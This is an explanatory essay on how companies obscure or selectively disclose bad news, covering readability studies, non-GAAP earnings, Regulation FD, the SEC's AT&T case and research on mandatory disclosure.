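Legal exposure matters most when a company has already made an optimistic forecast, because bad news can make that forecast look misleading. Such a company may warn early to reduce its legal risk. A company that has never given guidance has less to correct and may stay silent for the same reason.

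If managers give no warning, the scheduled earnings report limits how long they can withhold bad news. Roychowdhury and Sletten (2012), in *Voluntary Disclosure Incentives and Earnings Informativeness*, found that investors learned more from earnings reports, relative to other sources, in bad-news quarters than in good-news ones. The difference was larger when managers had not disclosed the news voluntarily, and when they had sold more of their own shares than they had bought.

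## How do companies make bad news hard to see in reports they do publish?

A listed company has to report a bad year eventually, but its managers decide how easy the report is to read. They can describe a problem in long, dense sentences, or put their own, more flattering profit figure ahead of the official one. A fully skeptical reader would assume the worst about an obscure report, just as they would about a vague answer. Most of the evidence is about whether real investors react this way.

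### Scoring a sentence

Researchers often measure the difficulty of a text with the Fog index, which Robert Gunning devised. It estimates how many years of formal education a reader needs to understand the text in one reading:

Fog = 0.4 × (average words per sentence + percentage of words with three or more syllables)

Suppose the maker of electric heaters writes, "Thermal events in some of our heaters led to customer refunds and remediation costs, which reduced the company's operating income." The sentence has 20 words, and four of them (20%) have at least three syllables: "customer", "remediation", "company's" and "operating". Its score is 0.4 × (20 + 20) = 16, which counts as difficult. A score between 12 and 14 is supposedly ideal, and 18 or more counts as unreadable. The plainer sentence "Some of our heaters caught fire, so we paid refunds and made less money" scores 5.6.

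In *Annual report readability, current earnings, and earnings persistence*, Li (2008) used the index to test whether companies with poor results write less readable reports. The idea came from Robert Bloomfield, who had argued that share prices don't fully reflect information that is hard to extract, which would give managers a reason to obscure bad news. The 55,719 annual reports in the article's 2006 draft, filed between 1994 and 2004, had an average Fog score of 19.4, compared with 15.2 for *Wall Street Journal* editorials.

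Companies with losses wrote reports that were harder to read, but Li called the difference small. After controlling for size, volatility and other factors, their reports scored 0.16 points higher for reading difficulty, equivalent to two extra words in every five sentences. Their reports were also about 20% longer.

Li's stronger result was that when a profitable company's report was harder to read, less of its profit carried over to the next year. The share that carried over was about five percentage points lower at the 75th percentile of Fog scores than at the 25th. One would expect this if managers use dense text to keep investors from noticing that a good year was a fluke. The link was stronger where employees held more unexercised stock options, and managers with many such options may want to delay bad news.

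However, Li found little sign of the opposite tactic, in which managers use dense text to hide that losses will continue. Readability also did not predict share returns over the next four years, so investors were apparently not fooled. Li admitted that the benefit to managers remained a puzzle. Unusual profits may simply take more explaining. Siano and Wysocki, in *Primacy of Numbers*, found that the link between readability and profitability largely disappears once researchers account for how many numbers the MD&A contains.

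Loughran and McDonald (2014) argued in *Measuring Readability in Financial Disclosures* that the Fog index is itself a poor fit for financial reports, because most of the long words in them are ordinary business words such as "company", "operations" and "management". In the heater company's sentence, replacing "customer" with "buyer" and "company's" with "firm's" would cut the score from 16 to 12, which is in the ideal range, but readers still wouldn't learn that the heaters caught fire. The phrase that hides the fires, "thermal events", contains no words that the index counts as long.

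Loughran and McDonald proposed measuring the size of the file a company submits to the SEC. After controlling for other variables, they found that companies with larger files had more volatile share prices after filing, larger earnings surprises and more disagreement among their analysts. They concluded that the SEC should worry less about style and encourage managers to write more concisely.

File size is also a flawed measure, because a bank with branches in forty countries will file more than a chain of bakeries even if both are equally candid. Loughran and McDonald did not think this explained their results, but in *Textual Analysis in Finance* (2021) they suggested that researchers measure a company's complexity instead of the readability of its reports.

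### Evasive or just complicated?

A drug company needs technical language to explain a failed trial, even if its managers are frank. Bushee, Gow and Taylor (2018), in *Linguistic Complexity in Firm Disclosures*, tried to separate this necessary complexity from obfuscation. They studied earnings calls, where managers give a prepared presentation and then answer analysts' questions. Analysts have little reason to be obscure, so the complexity of their language gives some idea of how complicated the subject is. Bushee and colleagues treated the part of managers' linguistic complexity that rose and fell with the analysts' as informative, and the rest as obfuscation.

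Information asymmetry among investors was lower when managers used complex language to inform and higher when they used it to obfuscate. In a summary of the research, Arnold (2018) reports that obfuscation reduced liquidity, the ease of trading a share without moving its price, by as much as 12%. A study that doesn't separate the two uses could easily find no effect, because their effects partly cancel out.

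The method depends on analysts being a good benchmark. If an evasive answer forces an analyst into a convoluted follow-up question, the method will count some of the evasion as information. It will also count a chief executive who habitually rambles as obfuscating, even in a good quarter. Still, the distinction between information and obfuscation matters for policy. Barth, Mansouri and Woebbeking (2025) found that precise language, including technical terms, helps experts exchange information on earnings calls, so a rule that banned jargon might help small shareholders follow a call but make it less useful to analysts.

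### Longer reports with less in them

Annual reports have grown enormously. Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2017), in *The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure*, examined 75,991 annual reports and found that the median length rose from about 23,000 words in 1996 to almost 50,000 in 2013. They also counted three kinds of uninformative text:

| Kind of text | How they identified it | Words in such sentences, median report |
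|---|---|---|
| Sticky | Eight-word phrases from the same company's previous report | 22,500 |
| Boilerplate | Four-word phrases that are extremely common across companies that year | 10,882 |
| Redundant | Whole sentences repeated within the report | 2,276 |

A sentence can fall into more than one of the three groups. The median report over the whole period had 37,370 words, so sentences that reused wording from the year before made up about 60% of a typical report. Sentences in all three groups became more common, while reports mentioned fewer specific people, places, dates and amounts per thousand words.

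To find out what had been added, Dyer and colleagues used software that sorts text into topics based on which words tend to appear together. Three of the 150 topics it identified accounted for virtually all the growth: risk factors, internal controls, and the valuation of assets, including write-downs. Each topic expanded sharply when a new rule required companies to discuss it. Companies often wrote at length even when a rule was less relevant to them, and their text was especially generic.

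Most of the growth therefore comes from compliance, and hiding bad news explains little of it. In *The Ever-Expanding 10-K*, their summary of the research, Dyer and his co-authors note that some people blame corporate lawyers, who advise companies to include every related detail in case somebody sues. They also found that only the risk factors seemed to contain information that was new to the market. But the extra text, whatever its purpose, helps a company that wants to hide something, because a new sentence about fires is much harder to find among 50,000 words mostly repeated from last year's report.

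Investors do miss such sentences. On February 23, 2010, Baxter International, a maker of medical products, filed an annual report that differed more than usual from the previous one. In the earlier report, Baxter had mentioned possible further charges related to Colleague, its infusion pump. In the new one, it warned that these charges could be "substantial" and include "significant asset impairments", meaning write-downs. It also used the word "recall" 50% more often. The share price barely moved. Two months later, the *New York Times* reported that regulators were tightening their rules on infusion pumps, and ten days after that, it reported a recall of Baxter's pumps. The shares fell by more than 20% in the two weeks around these articles.

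In *Lazy Prices*, Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen (2018) found the same pattern across US companies between 1995 and 2014. They compared each report with the one for the same period a year earlier, using several measures of similarity. One divides the number of distinct words that appear in both texts by the number that appear in either. "We expect demand to increase" and "We expect weakness in sales" share two words out of eight, so they score 0.25. The first sentence and a version with only "worldwide" added share five words out of six, so they score 0.83.

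An investor who bought shares in the companies that changed their reports least, and bet against those that changed them most, would have earned an extra 0.34% to 0.58% a month. Changes to the risk factors were the most informative, with a gap in returns of 1.88% a month. Prices did not react when the reports came out, but moved over the following months as the news behind the changes became public. These moves did not later reverse.

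Li found that difficult language did not predict returns, but Cohen and colleagues found that changes in language did. These results suggest that investors cope better with a difficult style than with a new warning in an otherwise familiar document. The tables in an annual report show last year's figures beside this year's, but nothing marks which sentences are new. Using download records from the SEC's website, Cohen and colleagues found that prices adjusted more slowly when fewer investors had downloaded both years' reports together.

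It's less clear that managers were trying to hide anything. About 86% of the changes were negative in tone, and Cohen and colleagues suggest this is partly because shareholders mostly sue over bad news that a company left out. Disclosing bad news can help the company in court even if nobody reads the disclosure, so a manager may be content to write it and say nothing more. More investors may have started using software to compare reports after 2014, which should have reduced the profits from comparing them.

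### When software reads the report

Software now downloads far more company reports than people do. Automated downloads of 10-Ks and 10-Qs rose from 360,861 in 2003 to about 165 million in 2016, according to NBER's *Corporate Reporting in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). Some investment funds use programs that count a report's positive and negative words and trade on the result. Managers can learn which words these programs count as negative and avoid using them.

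Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening*, tested whether companies avoid words that software counts as negative. In 2011, Loughran and McDonald published lists of words that are negative in a financial context, and these lists soon became a standard input for trading software. Researchers had previously used mostly a general-purpose list from Harvard. Cao and colleagues compared companies whose reports attracted many automated downloads with companies whose reports attracted few. The tone of the two groups' reports moved in parallel until 2010. After that, the companies with many automated downloads used fewer words from the new lists, but not fewer from the Harvard list.

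This difference is hard to explain unless companies were writing for the software. On earnings calls, managers of companies whose reports were heavily downloaded also sounded more positive and excited, as measured by voice-analysis software. The published version of the research, which Cao summarizes, adds a second test based on the 2018 release of BERT, an early language model. Companies adjusted their tone more when they needed outside finance and less when the risk of lawsuits was greater.

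A company can avoid a negative word without hiding a fact. For example, it can replace "loss" with a minus sign without misleading anyone. But a program that searches for the word "fire" would miss fires described as "thermal events".

Companies are much less likely to mislead newer language models by swapping in synonyms, and these models can shorten a report as well as score it. Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev (2023), in *Bloated Disclosures*, used ChatGPT to summarize company disclosures. The summaries were far shorter and more clearly positive or negative than the originals, and they explained share price reactions better. *Bloated Disclosures* also found that companies whose text shrank most had less efficient share prices. Nikolaev withdrew the preprint in October 2025, so these results need confirmation from other research.

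A more recent experiment suggests that burying bad news still works on language models. Liu and Liu (2026), in *Reading Is Not Using*, took filings from 12 US companies and inserted a paragraph about a specific risk, such as a large legal settlement. They asked a model how likely it was to recommend selling the shares. In an excerpt of 2,000 tokens, which are pieces of text slightly shorter than a word on average, the paragraph raised the probability by 3.2 percentage points. The effect shrank as they added unrelated text. Somewhere between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens, well short of the length of a 50,000-word annual report, it became indistinguishable from that of a neutral paragraph.

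Even at 128,000 tokens, the model correctly stated the paragraph's details for all 12 companies when asked directly, so it had not overlooked the paragraph. The same thing happened with 20 real annual reports from which Liu and Liu removed a disclosure. An investor who checks such a model by asking it factual questions would therefore wrongly conclude that its recommendation takes the risk into account.

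More capable models kept responding to the risk in longer filings, and the largest open-weight model's response was still 3.4 points at 128,000 tokens. Giving a model more time to reason did not help, and having it summarize the filing in chunks was worse, because the summaries left the risk out even in short documents. Having the model restate the key facts about the risk just before deciding worked best, raising the response to 8.5 points in the longest filings. But this requires somebody to know which risk to ask about, the same difficulty Grossman's house buyer faced.

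Companies can also use language models to write reports. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) cites a 2025 paper by Chiu that raises concerns about this, though there is little evidence yet on how AI drafting affects what investors learn. It also reports that Uberti-Bona Marin and co-authors (2026) studied more than 30,000 US filings and found that companies now mention AI risks far more often but remain vague about what they are doing to reduce them.

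AI drafting could weaken the signal that Cohen and colleagues found. Changed wording is informative now because most companies copy last year's text unless they have a reason not to. If a model rephrased the whole report every year, a new warning about pumps would be one change among thousands. Software would then have to compare the reports' meanings instead of their wording.

### A second profit figure

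Managers can also draw attention away from a bad result by publishing a better one beside it. Non-GAAP measures often look better because they leave out certain costs. A table called a reconciliation shows each step from the GAAP figure to the company's own.

Groupon, which sold discount vouchers online, produced a notorious example when it applied to sell shares to the public in June 2011. It reported "adjusted consolidated segment operating income" for 2010, which it calculated as follows:

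| Groupon, 2010 | $ million |
|---|---|
| Operating loss under GAAP | −420 |
| Add back online marketing | 242 |
| Add back pay in the form of stock | 36 |
| Add back acquisition-related costs | 203 |
| Adjusted operating income | 61 |

Some of the three adjustments are easier to defend than others. Costs from buying other businesses may not recur, so leaving them out can help investors predict next year's results. Pay in stock uses no cash, but it gives employees part of the company at the other shareholders' expense, and most companies that use it do so every year. Groupon argued that online marketing mainly served to win new subscribers, which made it more like an investment than a running cost. But it had to keep spending on marketing to grow, and subtracting that spending turns the $61 million profit into a loss of $181 million. Groupon dropped the measure in August after SEC staff objected.

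Many exclusions are more reasonable than Groupon's. In *Assessing the Relative Informativeness and Permanence of Pro Forma Earnings and GAAP Operating Earnings* (2003), Nilabhra Bhattacharya and co-authors used figures from companies' press releases to compare non-GAAP earnings, then usually called "pro forma" earnings, with operating earnings under GAAP. They found that the non-GAAP figures were more persistent and that investors responded to them more.

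Jeffrey Doyle, Russell Lundholm and Mark Soliman reached a less favorable conclusion in *The Predictive Value of Expenses Excluded from Pro Forma Earnings* (2003). Companies that excluded more costs went on to generate less cash, which would not be expected if those costs were really one-off. Investors did not fully allow for this when the earnings came out, and the shares of these companies did worse in the following years. The study took its earnings figures from a commercial database of analysts' forecasts, and these do not always match the figures in companies' releases.

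Both results can be true. Suppose a company earns $60 million under GAAP and reports non-GAAP earnings of $100 million by leaving out $40 million of costs. If $30 million of those costs never recur and $10 million recur every year, the company will earn $90 million next year, other things being equal. The non-GAAP figure is a much better forecast than the GAAP figure, but investors who rely on it will expect $10 million too much.

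Flattering adjustments may also affect what executives earn. Nicholas Guest, S.P. Kothari and Robert Pozen studied S&P 500 companies in *Why Do Large Positive Non-GAAP Earnings Adjustments Predict Abnormally High CEO Pay?* (2022). Chief executives of companies whose non-GAAP earnings were far above their GAAP earnings were paid more than factors such as company size and performance would predict, although these companies tended to perform relatively poorly. Boards may be taking the adjusted figures too seriously, or weak boards may tolerate both generous adjustments and generous pay. The correlation fits both explanations, and neither suggests that companies made the adjustments purely to inform shareholders.

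### Which figure comes first

Managers also choose which earnings figure goes in the headline. In *Emphasis on Pro Forma versus GAAP Earnings in Quarterly Press Releases* (2005), Robert Bowen, Angela Davis and Dawn Matsumoto found that companies tended to emphasize whichever figure made their performance look better.

Giving a non-GAAP figure a prominent place in an earnings release affects some readers more than others. W. Brooke Elliott's *Are Investors Influenced by Pro Forma Emphasis and Reconciliations in Earnings Announcements?* (2006) reports an experiment in which nonprofessional investors judged a company more favorably when its release emphasized the non-GAAP figure, though a side-by-side reconciliation reduced this effect. Professional analysts relied more on the non-GAAP figure when the release included a reconciliation, apparently because the reconciliation made the figure seem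 more reliable.

In the US, Regulation G, which took effect in 2003, requires companies to publish a reconciliation of non-GAAP measures to GAAP and prohibits misleading non-GAAP measures. Under a separate rule in Regulation S-K, which governs the text of SEC filings, companies must give the GAAP figure "equal or greater prominence". This rule covers filings with the SEC and the earnings releases that companies furnish on Form 8-K. The SEC is reviewing Regulation S-K.

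SEC staff have published guidance on how they interpret these rules, which they tightened in 2016 and 2022. Under this guidance, a company should not put a non-GAAP figure in a headline without the GAAP one, present it before the GAAP one, or print it in larger type. It should not call adjusted earnings "record" without an equally prominent description of the GAAP result. The staff also object to measures that leave out normal, recurring cash costs of running the business, as Groupon's did, or that leave out one-off losses but keep one-off gains. They consider some measures so misleading that no explanation could make them acceptable.

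Regulation G seems to have improved non-GAAP earnings figures. Kalin Kolev, Carol Marquardt and Sarah McVay reported in *SEC Scrutiny and the Evolution of Non-GAAP Reporting* (2008) that the costs companies excluded became less likely to recur after the SEC intervened, but those labeled "special items" became more likely to recur. This suggests that some managers got around the rule by moving ordinary expenses into a category that investors expect them to exclude.

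Outside the United States, many companies follow International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS). A new standard, IFRS 18, applies to financial years that begin on or after January 1, 2027. Until now, IFRS has not defined operating profit, so companies have calculated it in different ways. IFRS 18 defines it and requires every company to report it, which gives investors a common starting point for checking companies' adjustments.

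The standard also covers management-defined performance measures, which are profit figures that a company uses in public statements such as press releases but that IFRS does not specify. The company must list them in a single note to the accounts, explain why it considers each useful, and reconcile each to the nearest IFRS figure. It must also show the tax effect of every adjustment and explain any change in method from one year to the next. Because the note is part of the financial statements, an auditor has to check it, whereas a US auditor mainly reads such figures alongside the audited accounts.

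IFRS 18 does not ban any particular exclusion. A company could still leave out its marketing costs if it labeled the result clearly and put the reconciliation in the audited note. The requirements also cover only measures built from income and expenses, which excludes free cash flow, subscriber numbers and sales growth. A company with a poor profit can still open its press release with one of those.

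## What changed when companies were forbidden to brief favored analysts?

A company can also withhold news from most investors by telling only a few of them. Before October 2000, many US companies gave securities analysts or large funds advance warning of their earnings, often in private calls. If bad results were about to push a share from $20 to $15, a fund that sold 100,000 shares after such a call would avoid a $500,000 loss, and the buyers would bear it instead.

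Managers also benefited from briefing analysts privately. According to the SEC's *Selective Disclosure and Insider Trading* (2000), they could use information to win and keep the favor of particular analysts. An analyst who depended on private tips had reason to write favorably about the company, and some companies reportedly shut their critics out of calls and meetings. Managers could also get an analyst to lower an overoptimistic forecast without issuing a public warning, and rivals were less likely to hear what they said in private.

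Insider trading law did not clearly prohibit selective disclosure. In *Dirks v. SEC* (1983), the Supreme Court held that an insider's tip is generally illegal only if the insider breaches a duty for personal benefit, so a finance chief who briefed analysts could say he was just doing his job. When the SEC proposed a ban, it received nearly 6,000 letters, mostly from individual investors who supported the ban. Securities firms and companies largely agreed that selective disclosure was wrong, but many feared a "chilling effect", in which managers unsure of what was material would stop talking to outsiders altogether.

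### What the rule requires

Regulation FD (for "Fair Disclosure") took effect on October 23, 2000. It lets a company say nothing, but a company that gives material nonpublic information to certain outsiders must also give it to the public.

The rule applies to US companies but not to most foreign ones with shares traded in the US. It covers statements by a company's senior officials and by anyone else who regularly talks to investors or market professionals, such as investor relations staff. They can't avoid the rule by having an assistant speak for them. An employee who leaks information in breach of a duty to the company does not count as speaking for it, though insider trading law may still apply.

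The rule covers only disclosures to brokers and dealers, investment advisers, large institutional managers, investment funds, and shareholders who are likely to trade on what they hear. The heater company's finance chief may therefore discuss the fires with a customer, a safety regulator or a journalist without announcing them to the market, but may not discuss them with a fund manager unless the company also announces them.

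A company can still share news privately with a fund manager who expressly agrees to keep it confidential. The rule also exempts disclosures to people who already owe the company a duty of trust, such as its lawyers, investment bankers and accountants, and most communications made in a registered sale of new securities. The SEC removed an exemption for credit rating agencies in 2010, and it does not appear in the current text in eCFR's *General rule regarding selective disclosure*.

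How fast the company must publish depends on what the speaker knew. If the speaker knew, or was reckless in not knowing, that the information was both material and nonpublic, the disclosure is intentional and the company must publish the information simultaneously. If the disclosure was unintentional, the company must publish promptly after a senior official realizes what has happened, which means within 24 hours or by the start of the next day's trading on the New York Stock Exchange, whichever is later. If an official discovers the disclosure on Friday evening, for example, the company has until Monday's opening. It can use a Form 8-K or another method that reaches the public broadly, such as a press release on a newswire or a webcast announced in advance.

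Earnings forecasts are the riskiest subject for executives to discuss privately with analysts. If an analyst expects 90 cents a share and an executive privately replies that the figure looks about right, the company has probably broken the rule, because even confirming a forecast gives the analyst new information. Managers may still give analysts immaterial details that help them complete a "mosaic" of information. For example, an executive might mention a second shift at one factory, and an analyst who has studied the company's suppliers might conclude that sales are rising. But the company can't get around the rule by breaking a material fact into pieces that look harmless.

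The SEC made several concessions to critics who feared that Regulation FD would make companies disclose less. A breach of the regulation alone does not count as fraud under Rule 10b-5, so shareholders cannot sue over it, and the SEC must prove at least recklessness.

### Less news from analysts

If analysts had been passing on private tips, their reports should have moved share prices less once the tips stopped. Gintschel and Markov (2003), in *The Effectiveness of Regulation Fd*, tested this by measuring how far prices moved, in either direction, when analysts published earnings forecasts and recommendations in the year before the rule and the year after. The price impact fell by 32% in their working paper and by 28% in the version published in 2004. The size of the fall also varied with characteristics of the brokerage and the stock that were related to earlier selective disclosure, a pattern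 that a general loss of faith in analysts would not obviously produce.

*Regulation FD and the Financial Information Environment* (2003), by Frank Heflin, K.R. Subramanyam and Yuan Zhang, tested whether the market as a whole was learning less under the rule. It compared share prices before an earnings announcement with the price just after it. If a share trades at $19 before the results and $20 afterwards, the earlier price was 5% too low. A smaller gap means that more of the news had already reached the market. The paper found that the gap shrank after the rule took effect. It also found that companies published many more forward-looking statements about earnings, while analysts' forecasts did not become reliably more or less accurate.

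Both results suggest that public announcements replaced at least some private briefings. They also fit Kothari, Shu and Wysocki's evidence that managers leaked less of their good news early once the rule took effect.

The ban should also have made ordinary shareholders less likely to trade with somebody who had received a tip. Dealers protect themselves against better-informed traders by widening the gap between their buying and selling prices, which raises trading costs for everyone. *The Impact of Regulation Fair Disclosure* (2003) found that this part of trading costs declined around earnings announcements, especially for smaller and less heavily traded shares.

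### A difficult two years to study

The rule took effect in an unusually turbulent period. Internet shares began to collapse in March 2000, the US was in recession for most of 2001, and the September 11 attacks closed the stock exchanges for four trading days. Enron failed that December. In 2002, investigations into analysts' conflicts of interest damaged trust in their research, and Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Gintschel and Markov's data end in October 2001, so they overlap with the collapse of internet shares but not with the scandals of 2002.

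Between August 2000 and April 2001, US exchanges also gradually switched from pricing shares in sixteenths of a dollar to cents (decimalization). The smallest possible gap between buying and selling prices fell from 6.25 cents to one cent, which would have cut trading costs even if companies had disclosed nothing new.

The rule's effect on volatility is hard to separate from the effects of these events. In *Stock Return Volatility Before and After Regulation FD*, Heflin and Subramanyam (2002) found that share prices were more volatile in the last quarter of 2000 than a year earlier, but doubted that the rule was responsible. Volatility rose when companies warned about earnings in advance and fell by about as much when they announced the actual results. Investors seem to have received some of the earnings news earlier.

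*A Re-examination of Information Flow in Financial Markets* reached a different conclusion by comparing US companies with foreign companies whose shares trade in the US as American depositary receipts. The foreign companies went through the same market turmoil but were exempt from the rule. The flow of information about them, as measured by volatility, did not change, so the paper attributes the increase among US companies to Regulation FD. That increase was temporary, even for small companies. *Regulation fair disclosure and earnings information* (Bailey, Li and colleagues, 2003) found no significant change in volatility around earnings releases after controlling for decimalization, but it found more disagreement among analysts, possibly because those who had once heard the same private hint now had to make their own estimates. However, analysts would probably have disagreed more in 2001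 anyway, because a recession makes earnings harder to predict.

The comparison with foreign companies is the better design, but those companies also had different businesses and home markets, and some followed the rule voluntarily.

### Companies that stopped talking

*Private earnings guidance and its implications for disclosure regulation* (Wang, 2007) studied companies that had probably been guiding analysts privately before the ban. It used a new measure to identify them, because private conversations leave no public record. Some of these companies replaced private guidance with public forecasts, and others stopped giving guidance. An average across companies can hide these opposite responses.

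In the earlier model of costly disclosure, a ban on private briefings can reduce what investors learn by making disclosure more expensive. If firm values are spread evenly from zero to $100 million, firms worth less than twice the cost of disclosure stay silent. Suppose a private briefing costs a firm $5 million, because rivals hear little of it, and a public announcement costs $30 million. Banning private briefings then raises the value below which firms stay silent from $10 million to $60 million.

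Small companies may have had more trouble replacing private briefings. Gomes, Gorton and Madureira (2004), in *SEC Regulation Fair Disclosure, Information, and the Cost of Capital*, found that the rule raised small firms' cost of capital, the return investors demand for financing them, and that other channels did not make up for the lost private one. The effect was stronger for firms with complex information to communicate and for those that lost analyst coverage. An analyst who can no longer get useful news by phoning a small company may decide it isn't worth following.

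In *Regulation FD*, a review of the research, Koch, Lefanowicz and Robinson (2013) concluded that the average company's information environment did not suffer, but that the total amount of information about small and high-technology companies fell. The critics' fear that companies would disclose less was therefore justified for some companies, but not for most. The loss of information about small companies may be compatible with the evidence that trading costs fell most for smaller shares, because a small company's shareholders could be less likely to trade against someone with a tip and still know less about the company overall.

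### Private meetings

Regulation FD restricts what managers may say in private meetings with investors but allows the meetings. A 2018 survey of investor relations officers by Lawrence Brown and three co-authors found that 70% of companies gave investors private access to senior executives. Bengtzen (2017) argues that the rule's permissive design encouraged a market in "corporate access", in which selected investors spend billions of dollars on meetings with managers and can lawfully trade on what they learn.

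In *What Are We Meeting For?* (2015), David Solomon and Eugene Soltes found that investors who met privately with a company's management, especially hedge funds, made better-informed trades. This suggests that the meetings do more than make investors feel better informed. The study compared one listed company's own records of these meetings with changes in the investors' shareholdings. One company cannot represent the whole market, and investors who ask for meetings may also do more research of their own.

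In *Corporate Jets and Private Meetings with Investors* (2018), Brian Bushee, Joseph Gerakos and Lian Fen Lee used the flight records of many more companies' jets to identify trips to financial centers that looked like rounds of investor meetings. Share prices moved more than usual around these trips, and analysts issued more forecasts. The flight records don't show what the passengers discussed, and executives also fly to New York to see bankers and customers.

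Neither study shows that managers broke the law. A skilled investor may learn a lot from immaterial details, or from how confidently an executive answers a question. But an outsider would see much the same pattern of trades if managers did reveal something material.

John Campbell, Brady Twedt and Benjamin Whipple looked for more direct signs of leaks in intraday share prices and trading volume, as described in *Did Regulation FD Prevent Selective Disclosure?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2016). In the version they published in 2021, they found signs that some investors traded on the news in Regulation FD filings before the filings became public. This is stronger evidence of a leak than a profitable meeting, but it doesn't show who leaked the news, and the company did not violate Regulation FD if an employee tipped off a friend.

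### AT&T's calls to analysts

In the best-documented case, AT&T's managers learned in March 2016 that customers were buying fewer new phones than expected, so revenue for the quarter would fall more than $1 billion below the analysts' consensus. The company had missed the consensus in two of the previous three quarters. According to the SEC's *Complaint and Jury Demand* (2021), AT&T considered filing a Form 8-K, but instead its finance chief told a webcast conference that he "would not be surprised" if the decline in phone sales continued. He gave no figures, and analysts did not lower their forecasts enough for AT&T to meet the consensus.

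Three investor relations executives then phoned analysts at about 20 firms, one at a time. The SEC alleged that they revealed internal figures for phone sales or the share of customers upgrading their phones. One executive allegedly passed off AT&T's own projections as the analysts' consensus. The table gives revenue forecasts from five of the firms.

| Firm | Last call before the change | Forecast before ($ billion) | Forecast after ($ billion) | AT&T's own figure at the time ($ billion) |
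|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | March 17 | 41.04 | 39.97 | 39.61 |
| G | March 22 | 41.75 | 40.18 | 39.61 |
| H | March 24 | 42.36 | 40.25 | 40.30 |
| Q | April 15 | 41.37 | 40.54 | 40.54 |
| S | April 15 | 41.69 | 40.57 | 40.54 |

The 19 firms that had already published a forecast cut it by an average of about $1 billion. Firm Q's new forecast matched AT&T's actual revenue to the nearest million dollars. AT&T beat the final consensus by 0.1%, or roughly $40 million.

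The analysts published more accurate forecasts soon after the calls, which arguably helped the public, but some clients and traders heard first. Firm A's lead analyst emailed colleagues, including traders, immediately after a call on March 9, and the firm did not publish its new forecast until March 22. The calls also made it misleading to compare AT&T's results with the consensus forecast. Investors could take it as good news that AT&T beat the consensus, although the company had talked the consensus down to a level it could beat.

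AT&T called the charges meritless. According to Cooley's *SEC Brings Rare Charges in Alleged Regulation Fair Disclosure Violation* (2021), the company argued that the calls concerned a widely known, industry-wide move away from subsidized phones, and that the SEC had cited no analyst who believed he had received material nonpublic information. Some of the SEC's figures fit the agency's account poorly. By April 8, AT&T knew that its revenue from phone sales had fallen by only 6.5%, but analysts who received calls after that date still forecast falls of 14.5% to 24%. Their forecasts for upgrades and total revenue were much closer.

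In *Opinion & Order*, Judge Engelmayer (2022) rejected AT&T's arguments that the rule itself was invalid. He called the evidence that the information was material and nonpublic "formidable", but considered it less certain that the executives had known this or been reckless, so he sent the case to trial. AT&T settled that December for $6.25 million and the three executives paid $25,000 each, all without admitting or denying the allegations (SEC, 2022). AT&T's penalty was the largest ever in a Regulation FD case and equaled about 20 minutes of its revenue that quarter.

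### Enforcement since then

Engelmayer noted that the SEC had enforced the rule "relatively sparingly". Earlier penalties against companies had not exceeded $1 million. In the only other reported case in which a company fought the charges in court, the court dismissed the SEC's case against the software maker Siebel Systems in 2005. In 2024 the sports-betting company DraftKings paid $200,000 after its public relations firm posted about its sales growth on social media before the company had released its results. According to JD Supra's *Social Media Posts Result in SEC Fines for Regulation FD Violations*, the firm quickly deleted the posts, but DraftKings did not promptly give everyone else the information.

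Shareholders cannot sue under Regulation FD, so the rule depends on the SEC, which now brings fewer cases of all kinds. Covington's *SEC Focused on Fraud as Actions Markedly Declined in 2025* (2025) reports that the SEC brought 313 stand-alone enforcement actions in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, and that its overall enforcement activity was the lowest in ten years. King & Spalding's *SEC Enforcement Under the Current Administration* counts only 60 more in the following six months, though the SEC usually files many of its cases near the end of its fiscal year. The agency's 2026 budget request provided for 1,178 enforcement staff, down from 1,424 in 2024, according to Gibson Dunn's *Securities Enforcement 2025 Year-End Update* (2026). The AT&T case required call records, internal emails and analysts' notes from about 20 firms, which is the kind of evidence a smaller staff will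 find harder to assemble.

The rule's text had not changed as of July 2026, but the SEC's proposal to make quarterly reports optional could make private meetings more valuable. Atkins (2026) points out in *Statement by Chair Atkins on Proposing Release for Semiannual Reporting* that companies would still decide how often to hold earnings calls and issue releases. But if a company published results only twice a year, its managers could meet investors while holding several months of unpublished figures.

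## Do mandatory disclosure rules make companies more transparent?

Regulation FD controls who hears a company's news, but a company can comply by telling nobody. Most disclosure rules go further and make companies publish. Grossman argued that such rules add nothing when disclosure is free and investors are skeptical, because companies would publish anyway. This is hard to test with modern US data, since listed companies have been legally required to report their main figures since the 1930s. Researchers have instead looked at markets that had no mandate and companies that suddenly came under one.

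### Streetcars without a mandate

In the 1890s, American streetcar companies were switching to electricity and raising money from investors in distant cities. No law required them to report their earnings. In March 1895 the *Commercial & Financial Chronicle*, then the main source of financial news, started a quarterly supplement that tried to cover every streetcar company in America. *Learning to Disclose* (Bourveau, Breuer and Stoumbos, 2020) used the supplement's first eight issues to test whether unraveling happens outside the laboratory.

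The setting nearly meets the theory's assumptions. A company knew its own earnings, and reporting them was free because the newspaper's subscribers paid for the supplement. Publication revealed little to local rivals, who could already see how full the cars were. The *Chronicle* also worked hard to get accurate figures. Investors seem to have relied on them, since earnings relative to invested capital explained 58% of the variation in the companies' share prices.

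About 75% of the companies reported their earnings in the first issue, and almost all did by the eighth, in November 1896. The better companies among the silent ones tended to report first, so the average quality of those still silent fell with each issue. This unraveling took more than a year and a half.

Bourveau and colleagues attribute the delay to companies reasoning too few steps ahead. Brown and colleagues gave a similar explanation for moviegoers' response to unreviewed films, though in that case the audience reasoned too little. A company that doesn't think strategically reports at random. One that thinks a single step ahead reports only if it is better than average, and each further step lowers the threshold. The estimates suggest that many companies thought little strategically at first and learned from each issue. Bourveau and colleagues acknowledge that other kinds of learning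 could produce the same pattern.

This is good evidence for Grossman's view, but the conditions were unusually favorable. Investors in every company wanted the same figure, and the *Chronicle* listed companies even when it had no earnings for them, so readers could see which companies had not reported them. Investors today have no comparable list of the product faults that companies leave out.

### The dispute over the 1930s laws

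After the crash of 1929, Congress passed the Securities Act of 1933, which covers sales of new securities, and the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which requires regular reports. In *Public Regulation of the Securities Markets* (1964), George Stigler asked whether the SEC's rules on new securities had helped the people who bought them. He compared new shares issued in the 1920s with those issued between 1949 and 1955. In both periods, the new shares trailed the market by about a fifth in their first year. Returns varied less in the later period, perhaps because the law had kept out frauds, but Stigler suspected that it had mainly kept out risky new companies. Critics found errors in his data, and the two periods differed in many ways besides securities law.

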